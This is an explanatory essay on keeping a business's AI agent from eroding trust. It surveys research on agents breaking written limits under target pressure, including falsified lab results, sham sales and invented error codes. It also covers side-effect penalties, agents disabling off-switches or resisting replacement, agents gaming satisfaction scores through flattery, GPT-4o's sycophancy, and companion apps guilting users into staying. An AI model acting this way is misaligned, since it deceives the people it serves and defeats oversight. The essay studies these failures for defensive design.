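Owners can fall into the trap by accident. If staff compare pairs of the agent's conversations and choose the better one, they will tend to choose the one that leaves the supplier happy, because they expect that to help later. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard training method can then wrongly treat this expected benefit as something good in itself.

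The last row of the table shows the remedy. Existing trust saves the shop ten quarters of rebuilding, each worth 3.25, so its shadow price is 32.5. The agent loses 32.5 points when it uses up the trust, regains them when it has rebuilt it, and gets nothing while the trust stays unchanged. Over a scoring period, this is the same as counting the closing stock and subtracting the opening stock. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell for adding rewards without changing which behaviour scores best. Counting changes in trust rests on the same idea.

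A mistake in the price also does less damage this way, because it counts once instead of every quarter. If the owner accidentally doubled the 32.5, an agent scored over three years would ask for the favour as usual and hold back only in the last five quarters. If the owner instead counted the level of customers' goodwill at 833 in every quarter, the same unit of goodwill would earn points each quarter until it wore off. An agent that planned ahead would value that unit at about 7,800, and would give customers presents that cost far more than they brought in.

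A floor also avoids hoarding, since the agent gains nothing by keeping more trust than the floor requires. But the owner has to set it at the lowest level acceptable for the shop, because a floor at the wholesaler's present level of trust would stop the agent from ever asking for the favour.

### Whether agents keep to written limits

A language-model agent usually receives a floor or a ban as a sentence in its instructions, which protects nothing if the agent ignores it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents follow such rules in 40 simulated jobs. Each job gave the agent rules and a performance target that conflicted with them. In one, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of 25 other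 patients and described this as correcting data errors.

Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 63% for Grok 4.20. Newer versions were not reliably better, and the rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge its own violations afterwards, it called 82% of them unethical. The researchers recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on which plans are available. An agent that treats a rule as a penalty can decide that reaching the target is worth the penalty.

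The agents broke the rules in 67% of runs when they prepared data for a journal article, but in under 5% when they did a nearly identical task for a grant application. An agent that keeps its limits in one job may not keep them in the next. Other language models scored the runs, and Li and colleagues designed the jobs to tempt the agents to break the rules, so the percentages don't predict how often a shop's agent would misbehave in ordinary work.

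A newer test shows more clearly what triggers the violations. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) had eight models make decisions over 30 periods and made the target harder to meet every ten. In one job, the agent set wages, and by the last ten periods the target wage was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models paid less than the minimum at least some of the time, and three never did. In another job, the agent had to keep risky investments below a fixed share. No model broke that limit in the first ten periods. In the next ten, when the agent could no longer reach the target within the limit, 87.5% of decisions broke it. In matching runs where the target stayed the same, no model broke either rule.

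An owner who sets a floor therefore has to check that the agent can reach its target without going below the floor. Most of the models here went from perfect compliance to a violation rate of 90% or more in one step, so watching for a gradual rise would not have helped. In a separate test, all eight models refused when a user told them to exceed the investment limit, but two of them exceeded it more than 90% of the time when left alone with a target for returns. Asking the agents to break the rule would therefore not have helped either.

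Where the owner writes the rule also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as by making a payment that still needed a second signature. The rule appeared either in the user's instructions or in an internal document that the task pointed to. Some agents were also told to keep going until the work was done, and were reminded whenever they stopped early.

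| Where the rule was | Runs that broke it | Runs that broke it when told to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98% of the cases where a persistent agent broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on its screen before it used any work tools. In a sample that Lee and colleagues examined more closely, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it. Agents most often got around a rule by using an emergency procedure that didn't apply. A shop that keeps its floors in a policy manual should copy them into the agent's instructions and be careful with phrases like "don't stop until it's done".

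A clear prohibition can work even on a capable model under heavy pressure. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran two competing coffee roasters, each with a revenue target of $20,000 and a warning that nothing else counted. In all three runs, the two sold each other coffee at absurd prices so that both could report the revenue. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either forbidding sham sales or warning of an outside audit, stopped the sham sales in all three runs of each version.

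The agents were still under pressure to reach the target, though, and began selling real coffee below cost. The roaster that Sugiura and colleagues tracked went from a profit of $187 to a loss of $2,065 with the warning and $3,896 with the prohibition. A ban protects only what it names, so an owner who bans one way of reaching a target should look for the next asset the agent will spend to reach it.

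Urgency may be especially hard for agents to resist. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that when agents had no written mandate to resist an employee's pressure to break a rule, claims of urgency brought compliance with the rule close to zero in every model. With such a mandate, Qwen 3.5 Flash kept the rule every time. gpt-oss-120b almost always kept it too, except under urgency, when it did so 63% of the time with no fine for breaking the rule and 45% with a small fine. The small fine may have made breaking the rule look like something the agent could pay for, but one result from one model can't establish that.

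The agent also needs an honest option that it is always allowed to take. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from an AI research group at the bank JPMorgan Chase, reports that agents invent things such as error codes when no honest answer would satisfy all their rules. The shop should therefore tell the agent that it may miss its target, leave a task unfinished or tell a customer that a person has to decide.

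Where software can enforce a limit, the owner shouldn't rely on the agent to obey it. A payment system can block spending over a budget, and a contract system can require the owner's signature. No system can check a floor on goodwill while the agent is writing an email, so the owner has to turn that floor into something countable, such as the number of refund requests the agent may turn down in a week before a person looks at them.

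## Penalising actions that close off options

When a rule stopped the coffee-roasting agents from making sham sales, they sold real coffee below cost, which the rule didn't forbid. Some researchers have looked for a penalty that doesn't need a list of forbidden losses. They take points from an agent whenever it reduces what it could do later. A robot carrying a box across a room would lose points for breaking a vase on the way, even if nobody had mentioned vases, because it could no longer put flowers in the vase.

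Most of these methods share one form:

score = task reward − β × change in options compared with a baseline

The baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and β sets how much options count. With a moderate β, a robot told to make an omelette will break the eggs it needs, because the omelette earns a large reward, but it will walk around the vase, because the shortcut earns little.

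### Counting what the agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, ask how easily the agent can reach every possible situation:

relative reachability penalty = average over all situations of max(reach from the baseline − reach from now, 0)

In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the agent can get to a situation at all and 0 if it can't. Taking the maximum with 0 means only losses count.

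Suppose a robot can push but not pull the only box in a stockroom of four by four squares. If the box is on one of the four middle squares, the robot can get it to any of the 16 squares. A box against a wall can only slide along that wall, and a box in a corner is stuck.

| Where the robot leaves the box | Squares the box can still reach | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for being irreversible |
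|---|---|---|---|
| Another middle square | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 4 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 1 |
| In a corner | 1 | 15/16 = 0.94 | 1 |

The last column shows a simpler rule that gives a penalty of 1 whenever the robot can't restore the starting position. A robot that has to push the box against a wall gets this penalty either way, so it has no reason to keep the box out of the corner. In a similar test by Krakovna and colleagues, agents under the simpler rule took a shortcut that left a box in a corner, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route that left it movable.

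### Counting goals instead of situations

*Attainable utility preservation* comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task, and the agent loses points when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

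- s is the agent's situation, and a is the action it is considering.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task, and R_AUP(s, a) is the reward after the penalty.
- i numbers the auxiliary goals, and Σ adds up over all of them.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. Later rewards count for less.
- ∅ means doing nothing.
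- The vertical bars make losses and gains both count as positive.
- λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs, like β above.

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent would score 0.5, before any penalty, by closing the second supplier's account. It has three auxiliary goals: restocking in a hurry, launching a new range and cutting packaging waste. It could score 10, 6 and 4 on these goals if it does nothing, or 4, 3 and 4 if it closes the account. The changes total 9, which is 0.45 of the original total of 20, and the penalty is this fraction multiplied by λ. Closing the account therefore scores 0.05 at λ = 1, so the agent closes it, but −0.4 at λ = 2, so the agent keeps it open.

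Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, because an agent might expect somebody to switch it off. If it disabled the switch, it could pursue more goals than if it had done nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough in their small test worlds, so the goals don't have to be good guesses. The researchers suggest that different goals tend to need the same things. For example, broken factory equipment gets in the way of making almost anything.

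### How the baseline changes the answer

In the stockroom example, the box is in the middle and a colleague is about to push it into a corner to clear the floor. The table counts both losses and gains in the share of squares the box can reach.

| What happens | Compared with the start, at every step | Compared with never having acted, at every step | Compared with doing nothing just now, once |
|---|---|---|---|
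| No colleague; the robot pushes the box into the corner | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| The colleague pushes it there; the robot does nothing | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot stops the colleague for good | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised for changes the colleague makes, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in a simulated restaurant, where agents took sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

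A baseline of never having acted removes that incentive but can give the agent a reason to undo its work after collecting the reward. Suppose the owner has asked the robot to keep the box out of the corner. The robot stops the colleague from pushing it there and collects its reward, but is then penalised 0.94 at every step until it pushes the box into the corner itself. In another of the 2018 tests, agents rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

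Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. The penalty applies only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open a door to leave a house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so letting it break adds no penalty and the robot has no reason to close the door. Similarly, once an agent has promised a customer an impossible delivery date, the customer will be disappointed by default, so the agent gains nothing by warning them.

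The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to a baseline in which the agent never acted, which Turner and colleagues had rejected. Researchers haven't settled which baseline is better, and the answer probably depends on whether an agent is more likely to undo its own good work or to leave damage behind.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues also turned the penalty into a reward. They imagine that the owner will give the agent another task, drawn at random, when it finishes the present one:

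future-task reward = β × average over possible tasks of γ^(steps needed)

With γ at 0.99, a task that takes ten steps counts for 0.90, and an impossible one counts for 0. The agent receives this reward when it finishes, plus a small fraction of it at each earlier step.

On its own, this reward would again make the agent seize the sushi, since some later task might need it. The method therefore compares the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing, and uses the number of steps the slower of the two would need to complete the task. A task that would have become impossible anyway then earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to keep it possible. Where actions have predictable results, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Its advantage is that an owner can more easily say what they might ask for next than which of a business's countless possible situations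 matter.

### Results in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tried their method on five small grids. The full version passed all five tests, but each variant that changed one design choice failed at least one. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the game, and the agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal.

The future-task method did well on similar grids. In a puzzle with two boxes, agents with the future-task reward left neither box stuck, while agents with no penalty and agents rewarded for reversibility left both stuck. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and agents using an approximation caused about one side effect per game.

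*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which coloured cells live, die and spread across a large grid. Agents trained only on the task did it well but wrecked much of their surroundings. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then added a penalty based on a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

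| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns near a few fragile cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns near more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns among cells that spread at random | 39% | 11% higher |

That is a good result for one arbitrary goal. But a crude penalty for any change from the starting picture caused fewer side effects in two of the tasks, though it earned less. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving. These worlds are all far simpler than a shop, where nobody could list the possible situations or calculate how well an agent could pursue each goal.

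### Measuring what people can still do

Recent work has looked more at the options of the people around an agent. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions determine what happens next. For example, a customer who gets the same reply whatever they write has no empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a related quantity, which they call power:

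power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

Somebody who can choose among four certain outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power, and somebody with two has 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, because the measure squares each result's probability of ½ to favour outcomes a person can rely on. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes an agent that adds up power across people in a way that gives the most weight to those who have the least. The support so far consists of proofs and simple worked cases.

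An agent that helps one person can take options from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) puts an assistant, its user and a bystander in small random grids. The bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of the grids, depending on the kind of assistant. The highest figure came from an assistant that worked out the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. It probably did so because the bystander's movements got in the way of that goal. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment led to gains for the bystander in about half of the grids where the bystander had been losing, but the user achieved less. For the shop's agent, suppliers are bystanders.

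Researchers have begun to train language models this way too. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues trained a coding assistant to write only the code that a language model can easily predict, and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a trial with 18 programmers, 14 said they preferred it to an untrained version. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's. The trained assistant made fewer and shorter suggestions, which may explain much of the preference. The method leaves the next decision to the programmer, but it doesn't measure whether they will have more options later.

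*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers.

Any such penalty depends on predicting what an action will lead to, but more prediction doesn't always help. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), giving agents forecasts of their actions' consequences lowered two models' safety scores by 3.4 and 1.9 points and raised a third model's score by 2.6.

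### Whether a penalty would protect trust

Losing trust does close off options, because many goals need somebody else's help. Suppose a wholesaler rushes stock to the shop 90% of the time when asked, but would do so only 10% of the time after catching the agent in a lie. If the agent thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, lying lowers its chance of getting rushed stock to

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.74

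A penalty on lost options can capture that drop of 0.16. But if the agent expects the wholesaler to fill orders the same way whatever the agent says, the estimated chance stays at 0.90 and the penalty is zero. An agent trained in a simulation like Vending-Bench, where its past treatment of others apparently doesn't affect sales, could easily have learned to expect this.

The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' study don't adapt to how the assistant has treated them, but Heitzig and Potham allow people to change their behaviour after seeing what the agent has done. In their 2025 version, people also plan for the worst action the agent hasn't ruled out, so the agent can increase their power by making binding commitments. For example, a supplier who knows the shop can't cut the agreed price can safely buy special equipment. Trust has a similar effect in business, but none of these studies measured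 it.

Even an agent with a good model of other people could reduce the penalty in ways the owner wouldn't want. If it halves its chance of being caught lying, the drop shrinks from 0.16 to 0.08. The ban on lying has to stay because the penalty rewards the agent for hiding the lie.

Another problem is that if the baseline is doing nothing, an agent that never answers a refund request is not penalised, however many customers it loses. Krakovna and colleagues described a similar flaw in 2018. If a car on a winding road would crash without steering, the agent driving it is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggested a better default, such as following the road. For the refund desk, that would be answering every customer and paying every valid claim.

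Attainable utility preservation also penalises the agent for winning a new supplier's trust, because that changes what the agent can achieve. An owner who wants relationships to grow would have to penalise only reductions in what the agent can achieve. The owner would then need another way to protect the off-switch, because the penalty on gains also discourages the agent from disabling it.

### Whose options, and which ones

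*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the methods from 2018 to 2020 protect what the *agent* can still do. If the shop's agent holds the only password to a supplier's website, the owner has lost options even though the agent has not. Turner and colleagues assume that the owner will correct the agent's goal later, so the owner can still have the agent do anything it is able to do. That holds only while the owner keeps the agent and it accepts corrections. An owner who may replace the agent needs to know what the shop could do without it, which is closer to what Heitzig and Potham measure.

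These penalties can also block steps that are irreversible but right, such as signing a good lease. The usual fix is to adjust the penalty's weight. Krakovna and colleagues used the largest β at which the agent still finished its task, and Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ gradually until the agent becomes useful. An owner can tune the weight this way in a simulation, but not by trial and error on real leases. No single weight will suit every action, so the owner also needs a list of exceptions, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer has a right to have it deleted.

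Counting also treats all options alike. If the shop has twenty packaging suppliers and one maker of a part in its best-selling product, the penalty for dropping any of them is the same. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people how much weight to give each option, and Turner and colleagues expect a few relevant auxiliary goals to work well. The owner then has to list things the shop may want to do, but that list is much shorter than one of everything that could go wrong.

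People can also lose options by ceasing to want them. The forum post *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* describes a simulation in which people chose repeatedly among four equally good actions while an AI nudged the value of whichever looked best. The nudges were 1/200 as strong as the random changes in value, yet people ended up choosing the same action almost every time. The post proposes a penalty, calculated separately from the reward, for removing any of a person's goals. A commenter objected that people value having good choices, so an AI that learned human values would protect those choices anyway. The reply was that human values are flexible enough for an AI to weaken that value too. The simulation is too simple to settle the matter, but an owner whose agent always recommends the cheap courier could well forget why the fast one was worth keeping.

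### Whether capable agents would keep options open anyway

Some contributors to AI-safety forums argue that no penalty is necessary. In their view, a capable agent has a selfish reason to keep many futures open if it expects to exist for a long time, can't foresee what it will need and may revise its own goals. They argue that such an agent would also leave people free, because people come up with ideas that it wouldn't have alone.

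The first half resembles the argument for quasi-option value, and it is sound where its conditions hold. They don't hold for an agent that is scored only until December, which does better by dropping the second supplier. They also don't hold for an agent with a fixed goal that is confident in its forecasts, because an option is worth nothing if no new information could change the agent's plans.

The second half is weaker, because an agent can keep its own options open by closing other people's. Yang and colleagues cite proofs by Turner and others that most reward functions favour keeping more choices available to the agent, which Turner and others treat as a form of power-seeking. Staying switched on is one such choice. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the standard argument that an agent has to keep running to achieve almost any goal. An agent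 that follows this reasoning would resist being replaced, and the freedom to replace it is one of the options its owner most needs. The agent would also protect people only while they were useful to it, as proponents of the argument accept.

### What an owner can do without retraining the agent

A shop that rents a language model usually can't change how the developer trained it, but it can control which actions need approval. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility, using rules that consider what the agent asks a tool to do. On recorded runs, a guard based on these levels stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify it. A simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data stopped 18. The guard added only nine approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The ratings are less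 certain. An AI-assisted reviewer settled on levels for 148 tools, and only 75 matched the paper's.

*POLAR* (2026) gives partial credit to an action that someone can compensate for but not reverse. This suits a shop that delivers a parcel late, since it can apologise but can't undo the delay.

An owner can also use the future-task method without the mathematics by listing about ten things the shop may want to do next year and occasionally checking how long each would take. The list might include getting rushed stock, moving all parcels to another courier, explaining to a regulator why the agent refused a claim in March, and running the refund desk for a week without the agent. If rushed stock took two days in January and takes nine in June, the owner should find out whether the wholesaler is short of staff or has stopped doing the shop favours.

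## Reviewing the safeguards once the agent is at work

The time a wholesaler takes to send rushed stock is a useful measure of trust while the agent has no reason to influence it. If the owner starts scoring the agent on that time, the agent can shorten it by asking only for goods the wholesaler has on the shelf, which does not improve the relationship. Any measure of trust can become less reliable in this way once an agent's score depends on it, so an owner who has set prices, floors and bans still has to check that they work.

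### How an agent can raise a trust score without earning trust

Suppose the shop asks customers to rate each chat from 1 to 5 and adds the average to the refund agent's score. The agent can raise the average without treating anyone better:

- It can flatter. It agrees that the courier is hopeless, praises the customer's patience, and refuses the refund anyway.
- It can choose whom to survey. If 800 customers would give a 4.5 and 200 would give a 2, the true average is 4.0. Leaving out half of the unhappy ones lifts it to 4.2.
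- It can discourage complaints. If it asks for an order number, a photo and a signed form, fewer people will complain about the same number of problems.
- It can win trust it doesn't deserve. It tells a customer that the law forbids refunds on opened goods, and the customer believes it and gives a 5.

The agent need not plan to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The owner can stop the second and third tricks by not letting the agent control the survey or the complaints form. Flattery and false explanations are harder to catch, because the customer sincerely reports being satisfied.

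### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and accidentally made it flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

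Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good results. It trusted the results and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

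The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The account is still fairly credible, because a company gains little by admitting that it overruled its own testers. The A/B test could hardly have revealed that approval was the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded.

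In a shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. This is difficult because, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, ratings arrive at once and in large numbers, while outcomes such as whether somebody regrets taking advice arrive late, if anyone records them at all. Training therefore tends to follow the ratings. They add that users complained both when the assistant was too affirming and when it became cold, so OpenAI could not have learned which version served people better by counting complaints.

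### Being trusted and being trustworthy

A party can be trusted without being trustworthy, that is, without deserving the trust. In the earlier example, the supplier's trust saves the shop $1,400 a quarter, $800 through credit and $600 because the supplier takes the shop's word about 50 faulty items. Suppose the agent starts reporting ten good items as faulty each quarter, at $20 each. The shop gains $200 a quarter, and the estimated value of the supplier's trust stays at $1,400 until someone at the supplier checks the items.

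The owner should protect trustworthiness first, because it is the part the shop controls and unearned trust can vanish as soon as somebody checks. The shop also owes customers and suppliers honest treatment, whether or not they would notice dishonesty. But the owner still has to measure trust, because trust brings in the money, and honest conduct that nobody can see may earn the shop very little for a long time.

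Trustworthiness is often easier to measure, because the evidence is in the shop's own records: the share of valid claims the agent paid, the share of promised delivery dates it met, and the share of factual statements in a sample of its messages that were true. These measures don't depend on customers' opinions. If satisfaction rises while these measures get worse, the agent is probably pleasing customers without serving them well. If satisfaction falls while the measures hold steady, the cause may be news about a competitor, or something the owner isn't measuring.

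Honesty can even lower an agent's immediate rating. Anderson and colleagues observe that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they are willing to say unwelcome things. An agent that admits a parcel will be late may get a 3, while one that promises it for tomorrow gets a 5.

### Companion apps that don't let people go

A measure can also rise because people feel unable to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Most of these apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they benefit when users keep talking.

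De Freitas and colleagues first tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, saying goodbye after four exchanges, and they repeated this 200 times on each app. Two people classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or whether they emerged from training, and the researchers leave that question open.

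Next, 1,161 adults chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, imagined using the app, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to stop using it.

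| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Is surprised the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says no | 1.59 | 73.8 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking. The curiosity reply, which hinted at something left unsaid, brought more than fourteen times as many messages as the neutral reply. People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. About three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. In a third experiment, the curiosity reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

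An app scored on messages would learn to use all five replies. If its owner also penalized it when users said they would leave, it would drop the last three and keep the most effective one. Readers rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but that did not make them plan to leave. So an owner learns more by asking customers what the agent did than by asking whether they will stay.

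The second column of ratings is weaker evidence than the first, because its raters read one scripted exchange and stated an intention. Intentions are a poor guide to what people do after a hundred such goodbyes. The neutral reply in that experiment was also somewhat curt, which may have made the curiosity reply look harmless by comparison.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, put an AI assistant built with OpenAI into customer service in early 2024. After a month, it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In a statement carried by FF News (*Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*), Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that errands took under 2 minutes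 instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a financial gain of $40 million.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been too dominant in how the company organised the work, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) adds that Klarna had stopped hiring for more than a year while it built up its AI. It then began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Headlines presented this as a retreat, and Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks within two weeks, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*.

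By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reported. Customer service and operations cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. But the number of active users had grown by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth, and the higher total doesn't contradict the savings.

The two statements about quality are harder to reconcile. Klarna's chief executive spoke of lower quality, but the company reported no drop in satisfaction and later said the assistant was on a par with human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and got little help with complicated problems. Both accounts could be true. If 5% of chats are difficult and satisfaction among those customers drops from 70% to 30%, average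 satisfaction falls by only two points.

A comparison with human staff can also mislead if the assistant gets easier questions. Suppose staff satisfy 90% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones. If an assistant takes over the simple questions and satisfies 70% of those customers, it will match the staff, who now handle only the hard questions, even though they would have satisfied 90% of its customers. To compare the two fairly, Klarna would have to assign similar questions to each at random, and its published figures don't come from such a comparison.

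In 2026 Klarna is still expanding its use of AI. Siemiatkowski said in February that the workforce would shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, largely because of AI, but that jobs built on "human connection", such as looking after large retailers, would remain, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. In November the company began offering a small group of users a personal assistant that also handles returns, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings*. Klarna has over 122 million active users, about 7% more than a year earlier. Growth was much faster the year before, but competition or lending terms could explain the slowdown just as well as customer service could. Klarna's course is good evidence that a company can come to think it weighed cost too heavily, but it does little to establish that customers' goodwill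 suffered, or by how much.

### What surveys say about withdrawn agents

Many other companies may have changed their minds, as Klarna did. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. The main reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%) and a lack of records to audit (16%). Among companies that described their safeguards as fully mature, the share that had shut down or rolled back an agent was higher, at 81%.

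Sinch, which commissioned the poll, sells communications services to businesses, and its product chief used the results to argue that such services should include more of the safety work. The headline figure also counts companies that withdrew an agent, not the agents withdrawn. If each agent has a one-in-four chance of being withdrawn, a company with five of them has a 76% chance of withdrawing at least one. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had agents running, and 98% planned to invest more, so most had not given up on agents.

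Sinch attributes the 81% to better monitoring, which lets companies see failures sooner. That is plausible, but companies with mature safeguards may also run more agents and so have more to withdraw. Either way, a company that has never paused an agent may not have checked for failures.

Customer surveys call for the same caution. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which 13.6% trusted an AI to handle complex requests and 30.4% did not trust it at all. Yet 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, the company behind the poll, sells AI agents for customer service, so it benefits from a finding that people dislike today's bots but would welcome better ones. These surveys show that withdrawals and irritation are common, but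 they don't measure how much business any company lost.

### A ledger beside the profit report

The owner's figures are more useful than any of these polls. Each profit report should come with a second page that lists what the shop had at the start and end of the quarter. The table shows such a page for a quarter in which the refund agent started refusing valid claims. Dollar amounts are in thousands.

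| | Opening | Closing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | | | +108 |
| Goodwill | 1.00 | 0.97 | −25 |
| Faulty items the supplier wants back, at $12 each to return | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 | −0.3 a quarter |
| Second supplier's account | Open | Open | 0 |
| Valid claims refused, in a sample of 50 | 1 | 6 | Already in goodwill |

Profit less lost goodwill comes to 83, when an honest quarter would have brought 100. But the goodwill figure is uncertain. If each reading comes from 625 customers, the margin of error on the change is about 46, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 71 to a gain of 21. The last row is much more informative, and the owner can have it within the quarter, long before customers decide whether to come back.

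Someone whom neither the agent nor its manager controls should take the measurements. Banks have a version of this rule. At Klarna, the board appoints and dismisses the internal auditor and decides the pay of the heads of risk control and compliance, according to Klarna's *Annual report 2025*. A small shop can ask its outside bookkeeper to draw a sample of refund requests and recheck them. The sample should come from the payment records rather than the chat log, which the agent writes. The agent shouldn't know which cases the bookkeeper will read. It also helps to keep one or two measures out of the agent's score, so that they stay reliable when the scored ones no longer are.

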